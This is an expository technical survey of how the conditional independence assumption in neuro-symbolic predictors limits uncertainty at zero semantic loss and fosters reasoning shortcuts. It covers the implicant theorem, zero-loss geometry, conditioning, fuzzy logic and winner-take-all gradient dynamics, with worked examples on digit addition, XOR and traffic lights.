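# Conditional independence of concepts and the bias toward deterministic groundings in neuro-symbolic learning

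## Neuro-symbolic predictors, concepts and reasoning shortcuts

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. Researchers use one branch of it, neuro-symbolic predictors, for classification under known constraints. A neural network first maps a raw input, such as a camera image, to *concepts*, which are discrete variables that a person can interpret, like the digit in an image or the presence of a pedestrian on the road. A reasoning component then derives a *label* from the concepts with rules that people wrote beforehand. These rules, called the *knowledge*, stay fixed while the network learns.

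If a car stops because its network detected a pedestrian, an engineer can trace the decision to that detection, and can also reuse the detector in a vehicle that runs on different rules. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) count explanation and reuse among the main benefits of these systems, but note that both depend on each concept having its intended meaning. Training seldom enforces this. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so the training data usually pair inputs with final labels only, and the concepts get no direct supervision.

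The standard illustration is digit addition. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić et al., 2019) describes DeepProbLog, which adds neural networks to the probabilistic logic language ProbLog. In the paper's addition task, the input is a pair of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and the label is their sum. The programmer supplies one rule: the sum is N if the first image shows A, the second shows B, and A + B = N. The network must learn to classify individual digits although only their sums are labelled. Once trained, the same classifier works without further training in a program that adds multi-digit numbers.

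### The label probability and the semantic loss

Write x for the input and c = (c₁, …, c_k) for a concept vector, that is, one assignment of values to all k concepts. Write y for the label and β for the knowledge, treated as a function that turns a concept vector into a label. A concept vector is *admissible* for a label y if β(c) = y. The network outputs a probability p(c | x) for each concept vector given the input, and the probability of a label is the total over the vectors that lead to it:

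p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all c with β(c) = y

Logicians call this sum a weighted model count because a "model" of a formula is an assignment that makes it true, and each assignment is weighted by its probability.

Suppose a network is trained on images of a 3 and a 5, labeled with their sum, 8. It gives the first image probability 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 2, and the second image 0.6 of being a 5 and 0.4 of being a 6. Multiplying these gives the pair (3, 5) probability 0.42 and the pair (2, 6) probability 0.12. Both pairs sum to 8, so the label 8 has probability 0.54.

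The usual training objective is the *semantic loss*, which is minus the logarithm of this total, here about 0.62. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* for networks whose outputs should satisfy a logical constraint. They interpret it as the surprise of drawing an assignment that satisfies the constraint when each output is sampled with its predicted probability. They also proved that it is the only loss, up to a constant factor, that meets a short list of axioms, and that logically equivalent constraints always give the same loss. They add the semantic loss to an ordinary loss, whereas DeepProbLog uses the same quantity as its main objective by maximising the logarithm of the probability of the observed label.

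The semantic loss is zero exactly when all the probability lies on admissible concept vectors, and it does not depend on how that probability is divided among them. In the example, a network would reach zero loss on this input by moving all its probability to (3, 5) or all of it to (2, 6).

### The independence assumption

A network that outputs a separate probability for every concept vector soon becomes unwieldy, because k yes-or-no concepts have 2ᵏ possible vectors. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, encode MNIST addition with 20 yes-or-no variables, one for each value of each digit. That gives over a million vectors, of which only 100 describe a proper pair of digits. Most systems avoid the problem by assuming that the concepts are conditionally independent given the input, so that the joint probability is a product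 with one factor per concept:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x) · … · p(c_k | x)

The network then needs 20 outputs in the addition task. A model of this form is called a *factorised model*, while a *joint model* has a concept distribution that can express dependence between concepts given the input.

The independence assumption comes from the formalisms on which researchers built these systems. A ProbLog program consists of rules and probabilistic facts, and each fact is an independent random variable. Manhaeve and colleagues give the example of a burglary with probability 0.1 and an earthquake with probability 0.2, where Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5 and John with 0.4. The state with a burglary, no earthquake, and only Mary hearing the alarm has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024. DeepProbLog keeps this product but uses a neural network to compute the probabilities. Xu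 and colleagues wrote the product directly into the definition of the semantic loss. *NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) treats the network's output as a probability distribution over the basic facts of an answer set program, a different style of logic program, while *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) starts from the database language Datalog. Both systems make the same assumption, according to *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025).

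Computation is the second motive. Weighted model counting is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and nobody knows an efficient method for that. Systems such as DeepProbLog use knowledge compilation, which rewrites the rules once as an arithmetic circuit, so that each new prediction takes only one pass through the circuit. Factorised probabilities suit this method because each concept's probability is simply an input to the circuit. The worst case is still hard, because if every yes-or-no concept has probability one half, the weighted count equals the number of admissible vectors divided by 2ᵏ, and computing it amounts to counting solutions. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that the compiled circuit can be exponentially large.

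Tractable reasoning does not strictly require independence either. Marra and colleagues call the belief that symbolic concepts must be independent one of the field's misconceptions, and describe independence as a modelling choice. A DeepProbLog programmer can create dependence by adding facts to the program, for instance a hidden coin flip that decides between two whole configurations of the concepts. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this point in their 2025 paper, but observe that shared benchmarks come with fixed programs and that nobody adds such facts to them, so in practice researchers train and compare the factorised form.

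The conditional independence assumption concerns the concepts *given the input* and places no restriction on how often concepts occur together in the data. In ordinary traffic, the red and green lamps of a traffic light are strongly dependent, since one is off whenever the other is on. A factorised model can still represent them almost exactly when the picture is clear, by giving "red on" a probability near 1 and "green on" a probability near 0. It can fail when the input is ambiguous. Suppose glare hides which of the two lamps is lit, though one of them certainly is. The correct belief puts one half on "only red" and one half on "only green". A factorised model that gives each lamp probability one half instead puts a quarter on each of the four combinations, including "both" and "neither".

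The assumption is also weaker than restricting the input to each part of the network. In a factorised model, every factor p(cᵢ | x) may depend on the whole input, so the probability for the first digit can change with the image of the second. A *per-object encoder* predicts each concept only from its own part of the input, often with the same weights for every part. Suppose the label is whether two binary digits differ. A factorised network that receives both images may map the images (0, 1) to the concepts (1, 0) and the images (1, 1) to (1, 1), while still predicting every label correctly. No per-object encoder can do this, because it would have to classify the same image of a 1, in the second position, as a 0 in one case and as a 1 in the other. Authors often adopt both restrictions, but results that hold for one need not hold for the other.

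### Three toy problems

Three small tasks recur throughout the literature on independence.

| Task | Concepts | Label | Admissible concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST addition | two digits, each 0 to 9 | their sum, 0 to 18 | one for the sums 0 and 18, up to ten for the sum 9 |
| XOR | two digits, each 0 or 1 | 1 if they differ, 0 if they match | (0, 1) and (1, 0) for label 1; (0, 0) and (1, 1) for label 0 |
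| Traffic light | red lamp on or off, green lamp on or off | whether the rule "not both on" holds | (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) if it holds; (1, 1) if it does not |

The traffic light example has two versions, and the difference between them matters for the dispute over independence. Van Krieken and colleagues (2024) use no images and no examples of the rule being broken. Their model consists of probabilities for the lamp states, which training pushes to satisfy the rule. In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) represent each lamp by an MNIST image, a 1 for "on" and a 0 for "off", and train on pairs that satisfy the rule as well as pairs that break it. A pair known to break the rule reveals both concepts, since only (1, 1) breaks it.

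XOR has no such informative case. Each label leaves two vectors open, and the two are exact opposites. (Some papers use a version with three binary concepts, where the label is their parity and each label leaves four vectors open.)

### Reasoning shortcuts

A predictor can get every label right with the wrong concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a self-driving car that is given the rule that a red light or a pedestrian means "stop". A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights produces the correct action on every image, because either concept leads to "stop". More data of the same kind cannot expose the confusion, even if the training set covers every combination of lights and pedestrians.

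The error becomes apparent when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the network into an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. Because the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the ambulance would not stop for them. The car would also explain its decisions wrongly, citing a red light on a road that has none.

The 2023 paper defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a concept distribution that achieves the maximum likelihood on the training data but does not match the distribution of the true concepts. Better optimisation or more examples can correct a model that fits the labels badly, but they need not correct a shortcut, which already fits the labels as well as possible. Later papers restate the definition in terms of *concept maps*, functions from true concept vectors to predicted ones, which makes it possible to count a task's shortcuts.

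Shortcuts arise when the knowledge yields the right label from wrong concepts and the network is flexible enough to learn those concepts. How wrong the concepts can be depends on how tightly the label constrains them. Marra and colleagues describe a variant of MNIST addition with three images, where the only supervision is that the first two predicted digits must add up to the third. A network that classifies every image as 0 satisfies this rule, since 0 + 0 = 0. Ordinary addition, where the sum is known, rules out this solution, but a small training set can still allow others. If the only examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network may read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right.

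Shortcuts are common in trained models. In the 2023 study, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, whose concept distribution is factorised, on MNIST addition with every pair of digits in the training data, and kept 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Of these, 96.7% had learned a shortcut. When they changed the architecture to classify each digit separately, the share fell to zero, which shows that a per-object encoder restricts a model much more than factorisation does.

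They also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Trained on labels alone, it reached an F1 score (a measure that balances false alarms against misses, out of 100) of 71.4 for the actions but only 39.4 for the concepts. With supervision on the concepts, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2, so choosing between the two systems by action score would favor the one with worse concepts.

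### Two assumptions about the data

Most theory in this area rests on two assumptions about how the data arise. The first is *invertibility*: the input determines the true concepts. In the 2023 formulation, a process generates each input from the true concepts and a "style", such as a person's handwriting, and can be reversed to recover the concepts. It follows that each input has exactly one true concept vector, which is how the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues states the condition. Clear images of digits meet this condition, but images from a partly blocked camera or of the traffic light in the glare do not. In such cases, the true concept distribution can contain dependence that no factorised model can represent.

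The second assumption is *determinism*, which means that the concepts determine the label. MNIST addition satisfies it because any two digits have one sum. The driving rule satisfies it only if it means "stop if *and only if* there is a red light or a pedestrian". If the rule is a one-way implication, it allows both "stop" and "go" when there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian.

When both assumptions hold, each input has one true concept vector and one label, and the true concept distribution puts all its probability on that vector. This distribution is a product of zeros and ones, so a factorised model can represent it exactly. In their 2025 paper, van Krieken and colleagues stress that this result concerns what the model can express, and that training may still produce a different distribution. For images of a 3 and a 5 with the label 8, a factorised model can assign probability 1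 to either (3, 5) or (2, 6), and the loss is zero in both cases.

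## What a factorised model can represent at zero loss

For the images of a 3 and a 5 with the label 8, a joint model can also reach zero loss by putting half its probability on (3, 5) and half on (2, 6), but a factorised model cannot represent that distribution. Van Krieken and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly which distributions a factorised model can represent at zero loss, for any constraint on yes-or-no concepts. Their description is based on the *implicant*, a notion that the logician Willard Quine used in the 1950s to simplify logical formulas.

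### The implicant theorem

For a fixed input and label, a factorised model consists of k numbers, μ₁ to μ_k, where μᵢ is the probability that concept i has the value 1. A concept is *certain* if μᵢ is 0 or 1, and *free* otherwise. The *support* of the model is the set of concept vectors to which it gives positive probability.

Under independence, the support contains every vector that agrees with the certain concepts, because the probability of a vector is a product of k factors, and a factor is zero only when the vector disagrees with a certain concept. If μ = (1, 0.3, 0.6), the first concept is certain and the other two are free, so the support consists of (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), with probabilities 0.28, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.18. No choice of the second and third probabilities can remove just one of these four vectors.

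A partial assignment gives values to some of the concepts, and its *cover* is the set of all vectors that agree with it. The partial assignment is an implicant if every vector in its cover is admissible. In other words, once those few concepts have those values, the constraint holds whatever the others are. The theorem (Theorem 4.3 in the paper) reads:

*A factorised model has zero semantic loss if and only if its certain concepts, with the values it gives them, form an implicant of the constraint.*

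The loss is zero exactly when the support contains only admissible vectors. For a factorised model, the support is the cover of the concepts with probability 0 or 1. So the loss is zero exactly when every vector in that cover is admissible, that is, when the values of those concepts form an implicant.

The theorem applies to every value of μ, so it holds regardless of the network's size, its training or the data. A larger network can compute better values of μ, but it still outputs k numbers. An implicant that leaves f concepts free covers 2ᶠ vectors, so a constraint with N admissible vectors allows at most log₂ N free concepts. If a label over 20 binary concepts has 1,000 admissible vectors, a factorised model at zero loss must assign probability 0 or 1 to at least 11 of the 20.

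The same reasoning applies to concepts with more than two values. Each concept has a set of values with positive probability, and the support contains every combination of values from these sets. The loss is zero exactly when every combination is admissible.

### The traffic light and digit addition

In the traffic light example, the rule excludes only the state with both lamps on. Write r for the probability that the red lamp is on and g for the probability that the green lamp is on. A factorised model gives the excluded state probability r · g, so the semantic loss is

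−log(1 − r · g)

and it is zero only where r = 0 or g = 0. The implicants agree with this. "Red off" is one, since the rule then holds whatever the green lamp does, and "green off" is another. The remaining three are the complete admissible vectors, and each of them contains "red off" or "green off".

At zero loss, this rules out the correct belief about the traffic light in the glare, along with every other belief that gives both "only red" and "only green" positive probability. In a factorised model, such a belief requires r > 0 and g > 0, so r · g is positive and so is the loss.

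In practice a network's output probabilities never reach exactly 0, so a model with a very small loss can still give some probability to both of the states that the glare leaves open, but only a little. A loss of 0.01 means that r · g is about 0.01. If r and g are equal, each is about 0.1, and the model puts 81% of its probability on "neither lamp is on" and 9% on each of the two open states. As long as r and g stay equal, the model can lower its loss only by putting more probability on "neither lamp is on", which is certainly wrong here.

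The driving rule, read as "if and only if", behaves in the same way. The label "stop" excludes only the case with neither a red light nor a pedestrian, so a factorised model at zero loss must be certain of the red light or certain of the pedestrian. It can be certain of one and unsure about the other, but it cannot be unsure about both and still give "neither" zero probability. If it gives each a probability of one half, it gives "neither" a probability of one quarter.

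Digit addition is stricter. If the label is 3, the admissible pairs are (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). A factorised model that spreads its probability evenly over the digits 0 to 3 for each image gives each of 16 pairs a probability of 1/16. Four of these pairs sum to 3, so the label has probability 1/4 and the loss is log 4, or about 1.39. The loss is still positive if the model tries to divide its probability between only two admissible pairs, such as (0, 3) and (1, 2). If it gives 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each for the first image, and 2 and 3 probability 1/2 each for the second, it also gives probability to (0, 2) and (1, 3), which sum to 2 and 4. The label then has probability 1/2, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

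For the label 3, a factorised model reaches zero loss only by putting all its probability on a single pair. If the first digit had two possible values, a and a′, and b were a possible value of the second, then a + b and a′ + b would both be possible sums, and they cannot both be 3. So the model must be certain of the first digit, and by the same argument, of the second. A joint model could put 1/4 on each of the four pairs and also have zero loss. The gap widens as the number of admissible pairs grows. For the label 9, a joint model can spread its probability evenly over all ten admissible pairs with zero loss, while a factorised model that is uniform over the ten digits gives the right sum with probability 1/10.

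This happens because the constraint is tight, not because it involves addition. If the label required only that the sum be at least 10, a factorised model could spread probability over 7, 8 and 9 for the first digit and over 3 to 9 for the second at zero loss, because all 21 combinations add up to at least 10.

### The geometry of the zero-loss set

Van Krieken and colleagues also asked what shape the set of zero-loss models has, since this affects how hard the set is to search. Each factorised model over k yes-or-no concepts is a point in a k-dimensional cube, with coordinates μ₁ to μ_k between 0 and 1. Each corner is a model that is certain of every concept, so it corresponds to one concept vector. An implicant corresponds to a face of the cube, where the coordinates of the implicant's concepts are fixed at 0 or 1 and the others vary freely.

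An implicant is *prime* if dropping any concept from it loses the guarantee. In the traffic light example, "red off" is prime, but "red off and green off" is not. Van Krieken and colleagues proved that the zero-loss set is the union of the faces of the prime implicants. For the traffic light, the cube is a square, and the zero-loss set is the two edges r = 0 and g = 0, which meet at the corner where both lamps are off.

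Every prime implicant contributes something to this union, even those that seem logically redundant. The paper gives an example with three concepts and the admissible vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Its prime implicants are "second on, third off", "first and third on", and "first and second on". The first two already cover all four vectors, so the shortest formula omits "first and second on". But a model that is certain of the first two concepts and gives the third a probability of one half lies only on the face of the omitted implicant. Some formulas have on the order of 3ᵏ/k prime implicants, which exceeds the number of concept vectors, so the description is exact but often too large to write out.

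**Convexity.** A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A loss function is convex if its value at any point between two others is never above the line that joins their values. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. The semantic loss of a factorised model is convex in the probabilities μ exactly when the constraint has a single prime implicant (Theorem 4.11).

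With a single prime implicant, the loss reduces to the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the required concept values. This is the usual supervised learning loss for the concepts in the implicant, while the other concepts receive no supervision. The label "go" in the driving rule has a single prime implicant, since it implies that there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, and so does the sum 0 in digit addition. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that such constraints are uncommon in neuro-symbolic tasks, where the goal is usually to learn from labels that do not determine the concepts.

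With two or more prime implicants, the set of zero-loss models is not convex. Two zero-loss models on different prime faces can each be certain only of the concepts in their own prime implicant. Any model strictly between them is then certain only of the concepts on which the two prime implicants agree. These are fewer than the concepts in either one, and a prime implicant with concepts removed no longer guarantees that the constraint holds, so the intermediate model has a positive loss. In the traffic light example, "only red" and "only green" both have zero loss, but their midpoint, r = g = 1/2, has a loss of 0.29.

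**Connectedness.** The zero-loss set can be connected without being convex, like the two edges in the traffic light example. Van Krieken and colleagues draw a graph whose nodes are the admissible vectors, with a link between two vectors if some prime implicant covers both. The zero-loss set has as many connected components as this graph (Theorem 4.13). Their proof also gives a simpler test for binary concepts. The zero-loss set is connected exactly when one can get from any admissible vector to any other by changing one concept at a time without leaving the admissible set.

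The allowed states of the traffic light are connected, because one can switch off the red lamp and then switch on the green one. The solutions for XOR are disconnected, because changing a single digit always changes the label. For the same reason, the parity of three concepts has four isolated points for each label. Addition is also disconnected, since changing one digit changes the sum. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, summarise the 2024 result as if the minima were always a disconnected collection of corners. This is too strong, since the original claim is that they are usually disconnected, and the traffic light is an exception.

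XOR shows how a factorised model's zero-loss solutions can be separated. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second digits are 1, and let the label be 1, meaning that the digits differ. The label's probability is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), which equals 1 only at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any path between these corners must cross the line a = b, where the label's probability is 2a(1 − a), which is at most 1/2. The loss on this line is therefore at least log 2, or about 0.69, and is lowest at a = b = 1/2. Marconato and colleagues use this point in their overview to illustrate the limits of independence. Each digit has the right probability for an even mixture of the two solutions, but the model predicts the label no better than a coin flip.

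Zero-loss sets can have more complicated shapes. In one of the paper's examples, with three concepts, the constraint excludes only the vectors (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Edges of the cube join the six admissible vectors into a closed ring. A model can move between any two points on the ring at zero loss, but the ring encloses a hole. Van Krieken and colleagues note that algebraic methods can count such holes for any formula. They suggest that many holes mean more complicated paths for an optimiser, but they did not test this.

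A joint model assigns one probability to each concept vector, and these probabilities add up to 1. The label's probability is the sum of those for the admissible vectors. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of this sum, so it is convex in the joint probabilities whatever the constraint. The loss is zero whenever all the probability falls on admissible vectors, however it is divided among them, so the zero-loss set is convex and therefore connected.

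| Constraint | Prime implicants | Zero-loss set, factorised model | Zero-loss set, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two concepts is on | "first on" | one edge | the same edge |
| Traffic light, rule holds | "red off", "green off" | two edges that meet at "both off" | a filled triangle |
| XOR, label 1 | the 2 admissible vectors | 2 separate points | the line between these points |
| Addition, label 3 | the 4 admissible pairs | 4 separate points | a solid tetrahedron |
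| Addition, label 9 | the 10 admissible pairs | 10 separate points | all mixtures of the 10 pairs |

These statements all concern a network's output probabilities, not its weights. The loss is not convex in the weights even when it is convex in the output probabilities, so the result for joint models does not guarantee easy training. It also does not guarantee that training will end with an even mixture, because the corners of the triangle or tetrahedron have zero loss too.

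### Conditioning on the constraint

A common counterargument, according to van Krieken and colleagues, is that the network could output a factorised distribution and then condition it on the constraint. Conditioning removes the inadmissible vectors and rescales the rest to sum to 1. In the traffic light example with r = g = 1/2, it removes "both on" and gives each of the other three states probability 1/3. The resulting distribution is not factorised.

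Conditioning gives "neither lamp", "only red" and "only green" probabilities in the ratio 1 to r/(1 − r) to g/(1 − g). With r = g = 0.99, the ratio is 1 : 99 : 99, which is close to the right answer for the glare. Van Krieken and colleagues write that conditioning covers the whole triangle of admissible distributions. Strictly, it can approach an exact split between "only red" and "only green" as closely as one likes but cannot reach it, because that would need r = g = 1, where all three admissible outcomes have probability zero before rescaling.

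However, the semantic loss applies to the distribution before conditioning. With r = g = 0.99, the model gives the excluded state a probability of 0.98, and the loss is 3.9. With r = g = 1/2, the loss is still 0.29. Training therefore moves the model away from the settings that conditioning would turn into a useful mixture. Once the loss is zero, all the probability lies on admissible vectors, so conditioning changes nothing.

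Van Krieken and colleagues also proved that a conditioned factorised distribution is itself factorised if and only if a single implicant covers all the admissible vectors in the support of the original distribution (Theorem 4.4). If there is such an implicant, conditioning removes exactly the vectors that disagree with it, so the concepts in the implicant become certain and every other concept keeps its probability. (The printed proof mistakenly rescales those other probabilities, but this does not affect the theorem.) Conversely, a conditioned distribution always has zero loss, so if it is factorised, its certain concepts form an implicant by the implicant theorem, and that implicant covers its support.

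If r = g = 1/2, the support contains all three admissible states of the traffic light. No implicant covers all three, so the conditioned distribution needs a joint model. The theorem's condition holds if g = 1 and r is below 1, because conditioning then leaves only "green on, red off". The paper's discussion mentions only cases like this, where one lamp is certainly on, but the condition also holds if one lamp is certainly off, since conditioning then has no effect.

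Song and Hoehndorf instead put the conditioning into the training loss. They keep the factorised network and train it on the probability of the label given a set of background rules. This is the total probability of the vectors that satisfy the rules and yield the label, divided by the total probability of all vectors that satisfy the rules. They also allow soft rules, where a vector that breaks a rule gets less weight but is not removed.

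In a variant of their two-lamp example, the label "stop" means that the red lamp is on, and the background rule is that the two lamps are never on together. With the rule as a strict constraint, the ratio is r(1 − g) / (1 − r · g), which equals 1 when r = 1, for any g below 1. The loss no longer penalises a network that outputs r = 1 and g = 1/2 on an image of a red light, because the conditioning step removes "both on" afterwards. The network and rule together give the correct answer, but the network has not learned anything about the green lamp from the rule, so it is a poor detector when reused without the rule.

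Song and Hoehndorf also identify a limit that applies to both strict and soft rules. When the network puts all its probability on a single vector for each input, and that vector yields the right label (and satisfies the rules, if they are strict), the numerator and denominator of the ratio are equal. The loss is then zero whether or not the solution is correct. Background rules can therefore influence a factorised network while its probability is still spread out, but the loss cannot distinguish between these solutions once the network reaches one.

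### Fuzzy logic

Some neuro-symbolic systems use fuzzy logic instead of probability, treating the network's outputs as degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and replacing "and" and "or" with arithmetic operations. Van Krieken and colleagues apply three common versions of "or" to the traffic light rule, written as "red off or green off". The product version, a + b − ab, gives 1 − r · g, which is the quantity inside the semantic loss. The Gödel version takes the larger of the two values, so the rule is fully true only if r = 0 or g = 0, as before. The Łukasiewicz version, min(1, a + b), gives min(1, 2 − r − g), which is fully true whenever r + g is at most 1. (The paper prints 0.5 as the threshold, but its formula gives 1.) The zero-loss set is then a convex half of the square that contains r = g = 1/2.

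A zero Łukasiewicz loss does not mean that the model satisfies the rule, because r = g = 1/2, read as independent probabilities, still gives "both on" a probability of one quarter. Whether zero loss allows uncertain predictions also depends on how the rule is written. XOR written as "a and not b, or b and not a" has the Łukasiewicz value |a − b|, which equals 1 only at the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0). Written as "a or b, and not both", it is fully true all along the line a + b = 1, including the centre. The two formulas are logically equivalent, so the semantic loss is the same for both. *On a Convex Logic Fragment for Learning and Reasoning* (2018) accordingly claims convexity only for a fragment of Łukasiewicz logic.

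Training is also difficult because the gradient of the Łukasiewicz "and" can be zero. The "and" of n values is their sum minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative. If ten conditions are each true to degree 0.85, their sum is 8.5, which is below 9, so their conjunction and its gradient are both 0. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) states the same threshold for a useful gradient, and *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) shows that the derivatives of the two-value operators vanish on up to half of their domain. In the experiments in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (2021), losses with the strict Łukasiewicz "and" did not train, so it had to be replaced with a plain sum.

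### Free concepts, encodings and other inputs

Under the implicant theorem, a factorised model must be certain of the concepts in the implicant but can give the others any probability. Van Krieken and colleagues (2025) give an example with two concepts where the label equals the first. The model must be certain of the first concept and can represent any degree of uncertainty about the second. They concede that this example looks dull, because the label fully supervises one concept and ignores the other, but argue that a factorised model can represent uncertainty only in situations like this. Realistic rules can produce a milder version of the same situation. Given a "stop" label, a model that is certain the light is red can remain uncertain about whether a pedestrian is present, which may be correct for a foggy scene with a clearly visible light.

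Whether a factorised model can leave a concept undecided at zero loss also depends on how the programmer encodes the concept. Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits*, study rules from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of classes and relations. One of their tasks has three people, each either male or female. The first two are a married couple and must be of opposite sex, and nothing constrains the third, so four combinations fit the rules. If each person had one yes-or-no variable for their sex, a factorised model would have to fix only the couple's sexes and could leave the third person's undecided. But the ontology has separate variables for "male" and "female", and exactly one must be true for each person. This is an XOR constraint, so at zero loss the model must fix the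 third person's sex too.

Mashkova and colleagues describe the sets over which a factorised model can spread its probability as subcubes, where some variables are fixed and the rest vary freely. They used the proof assistant Lean 4 to check a theorem, based on this description, about mixtures of solutions that all fit the rules.

The same issue arises with digits. A network can output one distribution over a digit's ten values, or ten separate yes-or-no probabilities with a rule that exactly one is true. A single distribution lets the network stay uncertain about a digit that does not affect the label, whereas the rule on separate outputs forces it to commit to one value. Song and Hoehndorf replaced DeepProbLog's single distribution with separate outputs to make their comparison uniform, so their version can represent less uncertainty than the original.

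The theorem also concerns one input at a time. The 2025 paper explicitly states the earlier results for a fixed input and label, whereas a trained network uses the same weights for all inputs. When the traffic light task also includes pairs that break the rule, the network can learn from them what a lit lamp looks like. If it then recognises the lit red lamp in a pair that satisfies the rule, r is close to 1, so r · g can be close to 0 only if g is. The network is then correct and nearly certain about both lamps. Faronius and Dos Martires trained a factorised model on both kinds of pairs, and it learned the correct vector for all four lamp states.

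Their result is compatible with the theorem, because certainty is correct for a clear image. The restriction matters when several vectors remain possible after the network has used everything in the training data. Glare causes this for a single image, even if the network recognises lamps perfectly. In XOR it happens even with clear images, because a network that swaps 0 and 1 throughout predicts every label correctly.

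## How gradient descent picks one admissible answer

A model can be certain without justification because its form cannot represent uncertainty, as with a factorised model under a tight constraint. A joint model can represent uncertainty, but training can still move it to a single answer. The gradient of the semantic loss explains why.

### The update for a joint model

The simplest joint model gives every concept vector its own score, or *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Write p_m for the probability of vector m and P for the total probability of the admissible vectors, so that the semantic loss is −log P. Raising the score of an admissible vector m increases P at the rate p_m(1 − P), and raising the score of an inadmissible vector n lowers P at the rate p_n · P. Because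 the loss is −log P, dividing these rates by P gives the change in each score after one step of gradient descent with learning rate λ:

- an admissible score rises by λ · p_m(1 − P)/P
- an inadmissible score falls by λ · p_n

The factor (1 − P)/P is the same for all admissible vectors, so the most probable one gains the most. Suppose three admissible vectors have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and one inadmissible vector has 0.3. Then P is 0.7 and the shared factor is 0.43. With a learning rate of 1, the admissible scores rise by 0.17, 0.09 and 0.04, and the inadmissible score falls by 0.30. The new probabilities are 0.466, 0.214, 0.102 and 0.218.

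The step raised P from 0.70 to 0.78, which is its purpose. It also raised the odds of the first vector against the second from 2 to 2.18, and against the third from 4 to 4.55, although the label gives no reason to prefer any of the three. In general, one step multiplies the odds of m against another admissible vector n by

exp(λ · (p_m − p_n) · (1 − P)/P)

which is greater than 1 whenever m is ahead.

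### The winner-take-all theorem

*Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect for classifiers whose training examples each come with a set of possible answers. In partial label learning, one answer in the set is correct but nobody knows which. For example, an annotator may know only that a dog belongs to one of several similar breeds (Zombori, 2025, *Better Exploration for Symbolic Supervision*). In the related setting of disjunctive supervision, every answer in the set is acceptable. The standard loss for both is −log P, and Faronius and Dos Martires proved that the semantic loss is a special case, with the admissible concept vectors as the set of answers.

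The winner-take-all theorem concerns softmax regression, a single layer of weights followed by a softmax, trained by gradient descent on one example with the loss −log P. In the limit, the admissible answers that started with the highest probability split all of the probability equally, and the probability of every other answer goes to zero. Random initial weights almost never produce an exact tie, so in practice the probability of one admissible answer goes to one.

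The proof starts from the odds formula, which implies that a lead never shrinks. The score updates always sum to zero, and training can reach a stationary point only when some score is infinite, so at least one admissible score must grow without limit. If the leader starts with c times the probability of a rival, its score rises at least c times as fast as the rival's. The gap between their scores therefore grows without limit, whether the rival's score keeps rising or levels off.

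Training approaches the theorem's limit slowly, because the factor (1 − P)/P shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the constraint. The factor is 2.33 when P is 0.3, 0.43 when P is 0.7 and 0.01 when P is 0.99. If the model in the example had the same proportions among its admissible vectors but P = 0.99, one step would multiply the leading vector's odds over the second by only 1.003, instead of 1.09.

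The update formulas also give the speed of the final phase, when the leader already has nearly all the probability. With a single inadmissible vector, the loss then falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps, but a rival's probability falls only with the inverse square root of that number. Training a hundred times longer cuts the loss about a hundredfold but the rival's probability only about tenfold. So a model can have a tiny loss and still be somewhat uncertain, but the initial weights, not the data, determine how it distributes that uncertainty.

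The theorem does not cover networks with hidden layers, so the evidence for them is experimental. Zombori and colleagues compared softmax regression with a network of ten hidden layers on a problem with three outputs, two of them admissible. Both models converged to whichever admissible output started with the higher probability. Faronius and Dos Martires found the same effect in a convolutional network with a softmax over the four lamp states.

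Winner-take-all can also stop a network from fitting its data. In another test by Zombori and colleagues, two examples had the same input, but the admissible answers were A and B for one and A and C for the other. Only A satisfies both. They initialized the network with B and C more probable than A, so the first example increased B's lead over A and the second increased C's. Training still found A with 3 possible outputs, but it missed A in 6 of 30 trials with 10 outputs and in all 10 trials with 100 outputs.

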